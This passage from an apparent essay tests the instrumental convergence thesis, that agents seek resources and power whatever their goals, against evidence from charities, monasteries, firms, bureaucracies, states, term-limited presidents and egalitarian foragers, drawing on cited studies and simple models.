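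Someone who cared only about polio, the purpose in the founding statement, had no such reason. So the case supports convergence if the people in charge had the broader goal all along, and counts against it if they adopted that goal to save the organization. One way to find out would be to check whether they ever considered handing their volunteers and donor lists to a charity that already worked on birth defects, which would have helped sick children but not the foundation or its staff.

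### Rich monasteries

Monastic orders are a harder test because their founders renounced wealth. Under the sixth-century Rule of Saint Benedict, a monk could own nothing, not even a pen, though his monastery could hold property for the community. The Cistercians, who settled at Cîteaux in Burgundy in 1098, refused the rents and tithes that supported older abbeys. They farmed remote land instead, with lay brothers doing much of the work, and became leading wool producers. By the thirteenth century, many of their houses were collecting rents and tithes too.

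Francis of Assisi's Rule of 1223 barred his friars from accepting money or owning anything, even in common. But they needed housing, churches and books to do their work as preachers. In 1245 Pope Innocent IV declared that the papacy owned the order's goods and the friars merely used them. Pope John XXII ended that arrangement in 1322, despite protests from the order's leaders. The Franciscans are good evidence for the usefulness claim because they regarded property as a spiritual danger, yet found that they could not preach on a large scale without something very like it.

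An abbey could grow rich without its abbots setting out to make it so. Donors gave land in return for prayers, and an abbey had no heirs to divide it among. Suppose an abbey spends its whole income every year but receives gifts that add 0.5% to its land each year. After 300 years it owns about 4.5 times as much land as it began with.

The famous abbeys are also unrepresentative. Some orders became very rich, but a typical house did not. When Henry VIII's commissioners valued the English Church in 1535, Glastonbury had an income of more than £3,000 a year. Parliament's first act of suppression, in 1536, covered the several hundred houses with incomes below £200 a year.

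### Firms that keep the cash

A firm's shareholders usually want it to make them money, so it has a fairly clear test of when it has enough cash. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) defined "free cash flow" as the cash left after a firm has funded every project that earns more than the cost of its capital. Shareholders could earn more by investing this money elsewhere, so a firm that served only their interests would pay it out to them.

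Jensen argued that managers have several reasons not to pay out cash. A larger firm gives them more resources to control, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Firms often reward middle managers with promotions, and only growth creates enough new posts for this. Managers who pay out cash may also have to ask investors to fund the next project and answer their questions about it.

The American oil industry was his main example. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, people used less oil, and the industry ended up with too much capacity just as its profits soared. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. They kept exploring, although estimates of the average value of what they found ranged from under 60 to 90 cents for each dollar spent. Mobil bought a retailer and Exxon an office equipment maker, and these purchases were among the least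 successful of the decade. When an oil company announced more spending on exploration between 1975 and 1981, its share price tended to fall, whereas the share prices of ordinary industrial firms tended to rise when they announced more investment.

The share prices help separate the owners' goal from the managers', because investors would have welcomed more exploration if it had been a good means to profit. Jensen also cites Gordon Donaldson's study of 12 large American firms, whose managers sought to maximize "the aggregate purchasing power available to management for strategic purposes" rather than the value of the firm. Purchasing power is about as general a means as there is, since it is useful for whatever strategy the managers adopt next. But it served the managers' strategies at the shareholders' expense.

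Jensen's remedy was debt, because managers can cut a dividend when they like, but lenders who don't get their interest can take the firm to bankruptcy court. Phillips, Unocal and Arco bought back between 25% and 53% of their shares and cut their spending, and their shareholders made gains equal to 20 to 35% of each firm's market value. Phillips and Unocal did this only under threat of takeover, not because their managers had decided they had enough.

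### Agencies and their budgets

Government agencies have no shareholders, and officials who want more resources must persuade a legislature to grant them. The economist William Niskanen modeled these officials as always wanting the largest budget they can get. The model is best known from his book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). An earlier version, *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), lists what an official might care about: salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage, and how easy the agency is to manage or to change. Niskanen argued that all of these increase with the budget, so even an official who cares little about money and strongly wants to serve the public should behave like a budget maximizer. The model therefore depends on the claim that a single means, a larger budget, is useful for many different ends.

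Suppose that each further unit of an agency's output is worth *V* = *a* − *bQ* to the public, where *Q* is the amount it already produces. The agency offers its whole output for one lump sum, take it or leave it, so it can obtain a budget equal to everything the output is worth:

*B* = *aQ* − (*b*/2)*Q*².

The lowest possible cost of that output is

*TC* = *cQ* + *dQ*².

The agency expands until further output is worth nothing to the public, at *Q* = *a*/*b*, or until its budget only just covers its costs, at *Q* = 2(*a* − *c*)/(*b* + 2*d*), whichever comes first. In Niskanen's example, *a* = 200, *b* = 1, *c* = 75 and *d* = 0.25, so the first limit is 200 units and the agency stops at the second, about 166.7.

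| | Output | Worth to the public | Cost | Left for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive industry | 100 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Budget-maximizing agency | 166.7 | 19,444 | 19,444 | 0 |

The agency produces its output at the lowest possible cost, but it produces too much. The last unit costs about 158 and is worth about 33, and this overproduction cancels the whole benefit of the earlier units. Officials in the model always want more, and only costs and the value the legislature places on the output limit them.

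One prediction of budget maximization is that if a public service becomes cheaper to produce, the agency will expand it so much that total spending rises. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) compared this prediction, and another about the demand for public employees, with existing research and found support for neither.

The political scientist Julie Dolan surveyed senior American civil servants and the public about spending on 15 federal programmes (reported in Government Executive, 2002). The officials wanted more spending than the public on only two, the environment and foreign aid. On Social Security, 47% of the public wanted an increase, compared with fewer than 10% of the officials. The officials may just have known more about what the government already spent. But they also did not favour their own agencies, which is a better test of Niskanen's theory. Officials at the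 health department wanted less spending than the public on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled, and thought public schools more deserving of an increase.

State officials differ in how much they want their agencies to grow. Bowling, Cho and Wright (*Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats*, 2004) used eight surveys of agency heads between 1964 and 1998 and found that a substantial proportion wanted no expansion of their own agency's programmes and spending, or none of the state's overall budget. Arapis and Bowling (*From Maximizing to Minimizing*, 2020) analysed about 9,500 responses from 1974 to 2008 and found that governors, client groups and budget rules all influenced which officials preferred no growth. They caution that officials may request a different sum from the one they would like. In Finland, Kiander and Venetoklis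 (*Spending Preferences of Public Sector Officials*, 2004) asked senior ministry officials about their own and other agencies' budgets, and the answers partly supported Niskanen's theory that officials seek larger budgets.

Evidence from behaviour supports the model better. Hyytinen, Meriläinen and colleagues compared Finnish councils where a municipal employee had narrowly won a seat with councils where one had narrowly lost to a candidate from the same party. Chance largely decides such close races. One extra employee on the council raised municipal spending by about 1%, and the increase went to the employee's own sector. *Public Employees as Politicians*, Political Science Now's summary of the study, reports no direct evidence that these councillors were enriching themselves, but raises the question of why well-informed and public-spirited councillors would increase spending on their own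 sector instead of cutting it. One possible answer is that people who believe in nursing become nurses. A nurse would vote for the health budget whether the aim was better care for patients or a more comfortable job.

In 1983, Miller and Moe noted that most critics of Niskanen had attacked his assumption about motives. Officials might prefer slack (money beyond what the work requires) to a larger operation. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the political scientist Patrick Dunleavy developed the best-known alternative, the "bureau-shaping" model. He argued that senior officials care most about the quality of their work, and would rather advise ministers in a small, congenial office than run a large organization full of routine tasks and risks.

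Dunleavy also observed that much of an agency's budget does nothing for the people who run it. A department might spend £100 million on its own staff and offices and pass on £10 billion in pensions. A 10% rise in pensions would add £1 billion to its budget without changing its officials' pay or working conditions. They would have little reason to fight for the increase, and might be glad to move pensions into a separate agency. Niskanen thought a larger budget would make officials more likely to get nearly everything they want. Dunleavy thought that for many budgets an increase would barely change those chances, so *p* − *q* in the inequality (*p* − *q*) × *v* > *c* would be close to zero.

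Shaw (2004) tested Dunleavy's model on reforms in New Zealand's public service. The model explained the new structure of several departments and the motives of some senior officials, but it did not explain the variety of officials' motives or the influence of ministers. That variety is a problem for both models, since each assumes that officials mostly want the same thing.

### Organizations that stop

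All these cases attracted attention because someone kept going. Other organizations have closed, shrunk or declined to grow, and for some types there are rough estimates of how often this happens.

Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, disliked permanent endowments and required his charitable fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948. Atlantic Philanthropies, which the businessman Chuck Feeney founded, gave away about $8 billion and closed in 2020. When the Foundation Center and the Council on Foundations surveyed 1,074 American family foundations for a 2009 report, only 12% planned to close at some point, while 63% planned to last forever and 25% had not decided. Some foundations have a good reason to last, such as educating each new generation of local children, so planning to last is not always hoarding.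 It would help to know whether foundations with an achievable aim were more likely to plan to close.

Some campaigns have behaved almost exactly as the thesis predicts. The Anti-Corn Law League, which fought Britain's tariffs on imported grain, closed in 1846 when Parliament repealed them. Its leaders revived it in 1852, when a new government looked likely to bring the tariffs back, and closed it again once the danger had passed. In 1865 the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison proposed disbanding the American Anti-Slavery Society because slavery was ending. Most members wanted to continue until black men had the vote, and they dissolved the society in 1870, after the Fifteenth Amendment. The members with the more ambitious goal kept the society going longer, which supports the thesis more strongly than its closure alone. Freedom to Marry had a salaried staff, yet it closed within a year of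 the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling for same-sex marriage, so Michels's mechanism does not always prevail.

Estimates of how often organizations disappear depend heavily on the sample. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 American federal agencies from 1923, or 85%, still existed in 1973. David Lewis (2002) followed agencies from their creation and found that 62% of those created after 1946 no longer existed by 1997. Many of Kaufman's agencies were already old in 1923, so they had survived the years when agencies are most likely to fail.

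Most small firms never grow much, and their owners often prefer it that way. Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley reported in *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (2011) that about three-quarters of new American business owners wanted a firm they could manage themselves or with a few key employees, while the rest wanted it to be as large as possible. Many had started the business to be their own boss, and opening a second shop with more employees may work against that goal.

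Companies in the S&P 500 returned about $1.57 trillion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks in 2024, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* finds that mature firms that pay out cash account for most of the value and earnings on public stock markets. Jensen's oil companies were therefore not typical, at least of firms today. But Jensen may be part of the reason firms pay out so much. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, credits him with helping to make the governance of American firms more efficient. If managers pay out cash because owners have learned how to make them do so, the payouts are weak evidence of how much the managers would like to keep.

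### Why organizations accumulate

An organization can gain more money, staff and influence for at least three reasons. Its leaders may think these will help achieve its purpose. Its managers may want them for private reasons, such as salary or prestige. Or nobody may have aimed at them, but organizations that happened to accumulate resources survived and others copied them.

Michael Hannan and John Freeman set out the argument from survival in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977). They thought that organizations find it hard to change, so populations of organizations change mainly as new ones are founded and old ones close. Suppose that 500 charities keep a reserve and 500 spend everything they receive, that none ever changes its policy, and that 2% of the savers and 8% of the spenders close each year. After 30 years, about 273 savers and 41 spenders remain, and the savers' share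 has risen from 50% to 87%.

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell explained how organizations become more alike without becoming more efficient. Governments and funders impose the same requirements on them all, managers who are unsure what to do copy organizations that seem successful, and professional schools teach everyone the same methods. A hospital may build up an endowment because its funders expect one, or because its finance director learned at business school that well-run hospitals have them.

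An organization's behaviour counts as instrumental convergence in the strict sense only when it comes from reasoning about the organization's purpose, since the thesis says that agents seek a means *because* it serves their goals. Managers' private interests complicate this. If one official wants a larger budget to reform schools and another wants it to impress his neighbours, the two people have still converged on the same means. But when private interests drive the behaviour, the variety of organizations' stated purposes no longer helps the test, and the evidence from organizations becomes further evidence about people. An abbey and an oil company have very different aims, for example, but the abbot and the chief executive may both want comfort and respect.

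We can detect managers' private interests by looking for resources that serve them rather than the organization's purpose. *Are Bureaucrats Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?* found that senior public servants earned more for running larger organizations, and favoured the view that this rewards empire-building, although larger organizations may also be harder to run. *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?* (1994), by Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer, is a business equivalent of the lottery studies. It examined 11 firms that had received large sums from lawsuits without gaining new investment opportunities. The managers mostly did not return the money to shareholders, and often spent it on acquisitions that failed. The study concluded that managers wanted the firm to survive and stay independent with themselves in charge. The sample is tiny, but the design is better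 than comparing rich firms with poor ones.

To detect selection, researchers again have to include organizations that failed. If the survivors have large reserves mainly because organizations without them closed, selection is at work. If organizations built up reserves when their circumstances changed, someone probably decided to do so. The best model for detecting imitation is Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker's (1983) study of how civil service reform spread through American cities between 1880 and 1935. A city's own characteristics predicted whether it adopted the reform early, but they predicted adoption less and less well over time. The first cities apparently adopted the reform to solve a problem, and later ones because cities were expected to have it.

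The best evidence that organizations also reason about means comes from a study of American firms between 1971 and 1994 by Tim Opler, Lee Pinkowitz, René Stulz and Rohan Williamson (1999). Firms held more cash if their income was riskier or they had better investment opportunities, and less if they could easily raise money from investors. Neither a simple taste for cash nor copying the average firm would produce that pattern, although selection might have if imprudent firms had gone bankrupt. The study also found that successful firms held more cash than they would have if their managers had cared only about shareholders. This excess cash had little effect on investment or acquisitions in the short run, and firms lost it mainly when they made losses.

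## States and rulers

Realism, a school of thought in international relations, is the closest thing in social science to a theory of instrumental convergence. It concludes that states have to protect themselves, because no court can make their neighbours leave them alone, and that they will therefore seek power whatever else they want. A firm that expects trouble, by contrast, can build up cash, borrow from a bank or take whoever cheats it to court.

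### From insecurity to power

The textbook chapter *Realism* quotes the political scientist Hans Morgenthau as writing that whatever the ultimate aims of international politics, power is always the immediate aim. This is nearly Bostrom's thesis, but Morgenthau gave a different reason for it. According to a revision guide from Oxford University Press, "classical" realists like him believe that a will to power is part of human nature, a version of the evolved-drives explanation. "Structural" realists think that the lack of any authority above states would push states to seek power even if their leaders had no desire for it.

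Kenneth Waltz founded structural realism with his *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He assumed that states want to survive, and allowed that their other aims might range from conquering the world to being left alone. A state that has lost its independence can't pursue any of these aims. The Soviet Union and the United States had opposite political systems, yet both gathered allies, spied on each other and built enormous arsenals. Waltz thought they behaved alike because neither could rely on anyone else for protection.

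But Waltz's account of how states come to behave alike fits instrumental convergence less well than it seems to. According to adambrown.info's *Theory of International Politics*, a set of notes on the book, he thought the international system works "through socialization of the actors and through competition among them". States copy whoever succeeds, and those that do badly fall behind or disappear. These processes are imitation and selection, two of the rival explanations, and neither requires any government to reason about means and ends. Waltz declined to assume that states are rational. In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer (2009) objects that without that assumption, Waltz's theory is unsuited to explaining what states do.

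John Mearsheimer's own theory, from his book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), does depend on reasoning. The Wilson Center's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, a summary of a talk he gave about the book, lists five premises. In terms of the inequality (*p* − *q*) × *v* > *c*, they do the following work:

| Premise | Its part in the argument |
|---|---|
| No authority stands above states | A state in danger has nobody to call |
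| All states have some offensive military capability | Any neighbour could attack |
| No state can be certain of another's long-term intentions | A friendly neighbour may turn hostile |
| Survival is a state's highest goal | *v* is larger than almost any *c* |
| States are rational strategists | They pursue what they see to be useful |

The premises about authority, weapons and intentions support the usefulness claim, because they imply that power matters a great deal to a state's survival. Adding the premises that states are rational and put survival first leads to the pursuit claim. If nothing outranks survival, no other concern can make *c* large enough to stop a state from seeking power, as long as more power would make it even slightly safer.

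Mearsheimer thinks that more power nearly always makes a state safer. Gowan, in *A Calculus of Power*, traces this view to Hobbes and describes the result as a world without satisfied states. Waltz disagreed, because other states tend to combine against one that grows too strong, so that beyond some point extra power makes a state less safe. Mearsheimer replies that threatened states often leave it to one another to resist and act too late. Even his great powers do not try to rule the world, because he believes that oceans make this practically impossible, so they settle for dominating their own region. His theory therefore implies that geography, rather than states becoming satisfied with the power they have, protects humanity from a state with unlimited ambitions.

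The premise about survival is the easiest to doubt. Independence is useful for many ends, but people will give up a state of their own if they find a better way to get what they want. For example, the Republic of Texas joined the United States in 1845, and East Germany's parliament voted in 1990 to join West Germany.

### How threatened states have behaved

If states seek power because they are insecure, they should arm or find allies when a stronger state threatens them. The historian Paul Schroeder compared this expectation with European politics from 1648 to 1945 in his article *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994). He found that many threatened states instead hid, by declaring themselves neutral or hoping that the danger would pass. Others joined the stronger side, and a few tried to solve the problem by agreeing on rules that would bind everyone.

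The wars against Napoleon are only a partial example of states combining against the strongest. A grand coalition eventually defeated him, but Prussia stayed neutral for about ten years from 1795, and Prussia, Austria, Russia and Spain were each allied with France at some point before they turned on it. After 1815 the victors tried to keep the peace partly through regular conferences and shared rules.

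The political scientists Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman replied in 1995 that much of this is compatible with realism, because hiding or joining the winner may be a state's safest option. That is reasonable for a small state, which could spend everything it has on soldiers and still lose. For such a state, *p* − *q* in the inequality is close to zero. But "states do whatever seems safest" is a much weaker claim than "states seek power", and it is hard to think of any behaviour that would refute it. A realist could rescue the stronger claim by predicting that only weak states will hide, but Prussia, Austria and Russia were great powers. However, Schroeder argued from examples rather than a full count, so we can't say how often states of each kind hid.

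Costa Rica went further than hiding when the revolutionary leader José Figueres abolished its army in 1948, after a civil war of about six weeks. The constitution of 1949 prohibits a permanent army. Armies in the region had often overthrown governments, so Figueres gave up a defence against foreigners but also removed a danger to himself. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, praises Mearsheimer's theory as a major advance but criticizes it for largely neglecting domestic politics and institutions, both of which mattered in Costa Rica.

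The institution was a treaty of mutual defence among the American states, which came into force in the same week that Figueres abolished the army. Armed exiles invaded from Nicaragua a few days later, and Costa Rica appealed to the other members for help. It appealed again in 1955, when the United States sold it four fighter planes for a dollar each. A realist can fairly say that Costa Rica relied on other states' military power instead of its own. But if so, it could count on other states for protection, and Waltz and Mearsheimer assume that states can't do that. Later governments never rebuilt the army, even during the war in neighbouring Nicaragua in the 1980s.

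States that do seize land don't always do so for security. The political scientist Dan Altman collected 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 for a book, which he discusses in New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"*. He finds that the motives often concern image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers. As with Jensen's oil executives, these may be the private goals of a few people.

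### Countries that could have built nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons make a better test than alliances, because they protect a state from conquest more reliably than any treaty and we can roughly list which states could have had them. Ten countries have built them. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach counted about thirty that had, by 2012, built plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, the hardest part of making a bomb. Some of these plants were only laboratory-sized, so fewer than thirty countries could have made a bomb quickly. Still, only about a third of the countries with the key technology used it to build weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s.

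Realists answer that many of the others did not need a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all relied on American weapons for protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop developing their own. This also reduces the effective sample size, since one American policy may explain a dozen cases of restraint. But it does not explain all of them. Sweden belonged to no alliance and worked on a bomb into the 1960s before giving it up. Argentina and Brazil were rivals with no American guarantee of this kind, and both abandoned their suspected weapons programmes around 1990, after civilians had replaced the generals in government.

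In 1993 Waltz, a realist, expected Germany and Japan to become great powers again, with nuclear weapons, because it is hard for a country to refuse a position within its reach. In a later article he called nuclear weapons perhaps the greatest change in history in how states interact, but held that states still have to help themselves. More than thirty years after the prediction, neither country has nuclear weapons. Waltz's defenders can point out that American protection has lasted longer than he expected. That makes the failure less damaging, but it also means the prediction depended on much more than the structure of the international system.

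South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It secretly made six, and President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction soon after he took office in 1989. By then Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Soviet Union was withdrawing from the region, so the bombs had lost most of their use, while South Africa's isolation was doing it serious harm. If this was the reason, the government wanted the weapons as a means and gave them up when they stopped being useful, which supports the convergence explanation but not Mearsheimer's view that a state never has enough power.

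A less flattering explanation is that the white minority government, which could see that it would soon lose power, did not want its successors to inherit the bomb. The foreign threat and the government's hold on power were fading at the same time, so we can't tell from the timing which motive was stronger.

Ukraine is the realists' best case. Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that it should keep the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory, but it gave them up during the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine might never have been able to use the weapons, because Moscow had always held the launch codes, but Ukraine's experience is unlikely to encourage other states to disarm.

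Countries that have nuclear weapons disagree about how many are enough. In the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 warheads between them, while Britain, France and China had a few hundred each. Waltz thought a small force was enough, because once a state can destroy an attacker's cities, more warheads hardly change the attacker's calculation. The three smaller powers behaved much as he would have advised, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept building long after they had passed this point.

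### Presidents at the end of their terms

States have no desires apart from those of the people who run them, and it is easier to observe what those people do when the law requires them to give up power. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examined every country whose constitution limited a president's time in office at any point after 2000. Up to August 2018, presidents in 106 countries reached the end of their permitted time on 234 occasions. They made 60 attempts to get around the limit, and 40 succeeded.

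Sixty attempts on 234 occasions is 26%, although Versteeg and colleagues put the share of incumbents who tried at about one-third. Outside the strongest democracies, the share was about half. A few presidents are counted more than once. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia won an extra term by changing the constitution in 2006 and tried again when that term expired in 2010. Six of the 60 attempts would have benefited someone other than the incumbent.

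The study stops in 2018, and the cases since then are mixed. Xi Jinping began a third term as China's president in 2023, and El Salvador's legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2025. In Senegal, President Macky Sall postponed the election of February 2024, but the Constitutional Council overruled him, and he left office in April.

In 174 cases, then, the president did not try to stay in office past the end of the term. These presidents may have left because the law stopped them, because they expected to fail or because they no longer wanted the job, so the count does not show that most presidents would give up power willingly.

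The law alone seems to stop few presidents who are determined to stay in office. No president in the 60 attempts simply ignored the constitution. Two-thirds of the attempts relied mainly on amending it. In others, presidents asked a court to reinterpret it, adopted a new constitution that restarted the count of terms, delayed an election or installed a successor they hoped to control. All 16 proposals to abolish term limits succeeded. Only one court, Colombia's, halted an attempt, and courts contributed to 30% of the successes.

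When presidents failed to extend their rule past a term limit, popular resistance was usually the reason. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the legislature. Amending a constitution is a public act that gives opponents a reason to organize and a date to plan for, so a term limit probably works less by binding the president than by making an attempt to stay in power more likely to fail.

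Some presidents clearly left because they expected to fail if they tried to stay. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay, but said he never pursued it because he knew it would not succeed, so Versteeg and colleagues did not count him as having tried. They did count Frederick Chiluba of Zambia, who withdrew his support for an amendment the day before it was due to go to parliament, when he realized it might lose.

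Such calculations could account for a great deal. Imagine ten presidents who all want to stay equally badly. Success would be worth 100 units to each of them, and a failed attempt would cost 60, in disgrace or prison. A president whose chance of success is *s* should try only if

100*s* > 60(1 − *s*),

which means that *s* must be above 0.375. If their chances are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, six of them try and, on average, 70% of those attempts succeed. The other four go quietly. An observer would see a success rate close to the real one and might conclude that the four who left had thrown away a good chance of staying. In fact their chances averaged 20%, and they wanted to stay as much as anyone.

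The best evidence that some leaders don't want to keep power comes from those who could easily and lawfully have stayed in office. Nelson Mandela left South Africa's presidency in 1999 after one term, although the constitution allowed him two and his party had just won about two-thirds of the vote. He was 80, so he may have left because of his age. James Polk promised to serve only one term when he ran for the American presidency in 1844. According to his navy secretary's account, given decades later, Polk had four aims: a lower tariff, an independent treasury, a settlement over Oregon and the acquisition of California. He achieved all four and left office in 1849. Polk wanted much more power for his country, but he seems to have wanted office for himself only as long as it served his aims.

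However, leaving office does not always mean giving up power. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarians are more willing to obey a term limit that lets them come back later. Vladimir Putin became prime minister in 2008, while an ally held the presidency, and returned to the presidency in 2012. We should therefore treat 174 as an upper limit on how often a president no longer wanted power, and the true number may be much lower.

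Presidents who try to stay in office are a selected group, like other holders of high office, and their attempts do not show that they want power for its own sake. One may want to finish a reform, another may enjoy being in charge, and a third may want to keep power for Hobbes's reason, to protect himself, because he faces trial for corruption once he leaves. A researcher could estimate how much the fear of prosecution matters by comparing how often presidents with legal immunity after leaving office try to stay with how often similar presidents without it do.

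### The states that disappeared

A reader of today's atlas sees only the states that survived, which may make the pursuit of power look more common than it was.

Griffiths (2025), in *Colonization*, says that hundreds of states, mostly in Africa and Asia, had largely disappeared by the early twentieth century, and that this may be the largest extinction of states in history. The Correlates of War project's widely used list of states contains only 23 for 1820, all in Europe and the Americas. Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths count about 219, according to *Before Colonization*, a review of their book in Asian Review of Books. In their earlier, less inclusive dataset, presented in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011* (Griffiths and Butcher 2013), the number falls from 134 in 1816 to a low point in 1912, through conquest, unification and states joining one another.

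The shorter list has a second bias. A state generally needed diplomatic missions from both Britain and France to appear on it, and those two countries were more likely to send missions to states they took seriously. Most statistical studies of war and diplomacy that go back to the nineteenth century cover about a tenth of the states that existed, and the missing states include many that the great powers absorbed.

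The political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, reports that a recognized state disappeared every three years, on average, between 1816 and 1945, and that about a quarter of all states died violently at some point in that period. A state's location affected its survival more than its strength did. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, calls the relationship between power and survival "tenuous". States caught between two rivals were especially likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take them first. This happened to Poland when Austria, Prussia and Russia divided it up.

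This result might reflect the sample, which leaves out most weak states and so is poorly suited to showing the effects of weakness. Douglas Lemke's data are much broader. According to a short review by Gleditsch, they include territories that nobody recognizes, such as Somaliland, and rebels who keep a government out of part of its own country. *How States Die* (Lemke 2025) also finds that strength is unrelated to state death, and that states that win conflicts do not live longer. If both findings are right, selection has removed many states without particularly favouring the powerful. The survivors would then be a less misleading sample than one might fear, but Waltz's theory would lose much of the competitive pressure that is supposed to make states alike. The colonial conquests are hard to reconcile with this, since European armies were usually much better equipped than the states they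 destroyed.

Conquest of whole states became rare after 1945, so a country could neglect its defences and still survive for decades. This makes restraint easier to observe since then than in the nineteenth century. It may also have made restraint more common, if states seek power mainly to avoid conquest. Fazal attributes the decline in conquest to a norm against taking territory by force. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of Lemke's book, does not find the same benefit for recognized states in an analysis limited to the developing world. *Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* finds that seizures of small, undefended territories have not declined, and attributes the change since 1945 more to the decline of war than to respect for borders.

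The threat of conquest now seems to be growing again. *Conquests Are Back* (Fazal 2025) describes the norm against conquest as crumbling after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If states want arms as a means to safety, those most exposed to attack should be arming fastest. Poland, which borders both Ukraine and Russian territory, has roughly doubled the share of national income it spends on defence since the invasion, and now spends the largest share in NATO, or close to it. Spain, at the other end of the continent, refused in 2025 to accept the alliance's new spending target. The United States had made the same demands for higher spending of both countries, so the difference between them is better evidence that states arm for safety than the general rise in spending is.

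## People and societies that turn down wealth and power

A monk with no bank account, a hunter who gives away his meat and an engineer who retires at 40 all have less than they could have had. Their restraint may depend on their circumstances, just as Spain's modest defence budget may depend on not having Russia on its border. How far they count against instrumental convergence depends on why they stopped seeking more and what, if anything, would make them start again.

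### Foragers who store almost nothing

In *Egalitarian Societies* (1982), the anthropologist James Woodburn divided hunter-gatherers into two kinds. In an immediate-return economy, people eat their food the day they get it or soon after, and use tools that are easy to replace. In a delayed-return economy, they put work into things they will benefit from later, such as beehives, fish weirs and stored food. Someone has to guard these assets and decide who gets the yield, so people come to depend on one another in ways that make rank possible. P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies* reprints long passages from Woodburn's article.

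Woodburn found that six immediate-return peoples, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo forest and the !Kung of the Kalahari, systematically eliminate differences of wealth, power and status, at least among adult men. He argued that nomads' need to carry everything they own doesn't explain this, because the sanctions against accumulating things extend to beads, arrowheads and arrow poison, which weigh almost nothing. Hadza men keep such objects circulating by gambling, which takes up far more of their time in large camps than getting food does. They stake knives, pipes and metal-headed arrows, but never a man's hunting bow or the plain arrows he uses for birds, so a man who loses everything he stakes can still feed himself.

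Meat could be a source of wealth, since a few skilled men kill most of the large animals and these peoples know how to dry meat to preserve it. *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (Lee, 1969) describes one practice that prevents this, which is belittling the meat a person provides. Lee, an anthropologist who lived with the !Kung, bought a 1,200-pound ox for a Christmas feast for about 150 people. In the days before the feast, his neighbours kept telling him that it was a bag of bones, and one warned that people would fight over so little meat. When the butchers cut the ox open, the fat was about two inches thick, and everyone but Lee burst out laughing.

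They told him that they treat every successful hunter this way. Tomazo, himself a fine hunter, explained that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of the others as his servants, and "someday his pride will make him kill somebody". By calling his meat worthless, they "cool his heart and make him gentle".

In the inequality (*p* − *q*) × *v* > *c*, mockery raises *c* for a hunter who wants to be important. Compulsory sharing lowers *p* − *q*, because he gains little from meat he has to give away.

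### Did they simply want less?

The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins had a more cheerful explanation. He defined an affluent society as one in which people can easily satisfy all their wants, either by producing a lot or by wanting little, and he thought that foragers had done it by wanting little. David Kaplan's essay *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* traces this idea from brief remarks at the "Man the Hunter" conference to the opening chapter of Sahlins's *Stone Age Economics* (1972). Sahlins relied partly on Lee's estimate that !Kung adults spent only about 15 hours a week getting food. One !Kung man had asked Lee why he should plant crops when there were so many mongongo nuts in the world.

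If Sahlins was right, foragers were satisfied with almost no possessions, and the desire for ever more resources would be a recent, local habit. Critics replied that the 15 hours a week covered only finding food. Lee's later figure, which includes making tools and housework, was about 42 hours. He had also observed one camp for only four weeks, and the !Kung were sometimes hungry and lost many children in infancy. The criticism about housework is unfair, because office workers also cook and clean when they get home. But hunger is hard to reconcile with the idea that people could easily get everything they wanted.

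Even if the working week was short, that would not show that people want little. In a camp of 25 where everyone gets an equal share, a hunter keeps 4% of any extra meat he brings in, so he has little reason to go out again even if his wants are unlimited.

We can learn more from what people do once they can keep what they earn. Lee returned to the same village in 1999 and found that foraging supplied only a third of its diet. Since the 1960s the villagers, who call themselves Ju/'hoansi, had settled down and built up small herds of cattle, and they welcomed paid work. So their wants had grown, although foraging may also have become harder. But they were in no great hurry to get rich. When the government destroyed the district's cattle in 1995 to stop an epidemic, it compensated the owners, and the Ju/'hoansi were slow to spend the money on new herds.

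### What enforcement reveals

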